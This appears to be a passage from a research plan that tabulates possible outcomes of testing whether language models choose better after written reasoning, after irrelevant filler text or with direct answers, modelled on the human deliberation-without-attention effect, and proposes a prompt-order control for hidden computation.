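| Irrelevant text does better than reasoning and direct answers, while reasoning wins on simple choices | Models show a counterpart of the deliberation-without-attention effect |
| Reasoning does best, followed by irrelevant text | Hidden computation helps, but written steps help more |
| Reasoning and irrelevant text do equally well, and better than direct answers | The benefit comes from extra computation, not from what the model writes |
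| Direct answers and irrelevant text do equally well, and better than reasoning | Written reasoning spoils a good first answer |
| Reasoning does worse only when the facts are gone | Deliberation suffers from missing information, as critics suggested for people |
| All differences are smaller than 3 points | What the model does after reading the facts and writing its notes makes little difference |

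Reasoning would probably do best on questions with numerical weights. The result is harder to predict when the buyer gives only an order of importance.

If irrelevant text did help, researchers would still have to test whether the model was working on the choice while processing that text. Bos and colleagues tested this in people by telling some of them that they would face no more questions about the cars. With a model, researchers could put the buyer's priorities and the request to choose before or after the irrelevant text. If the text helped only when the request came first, the model was probably using it to work on the choice. If it helped equally in both positions, the cause might be simpler, such as less influence from the last car on the list.
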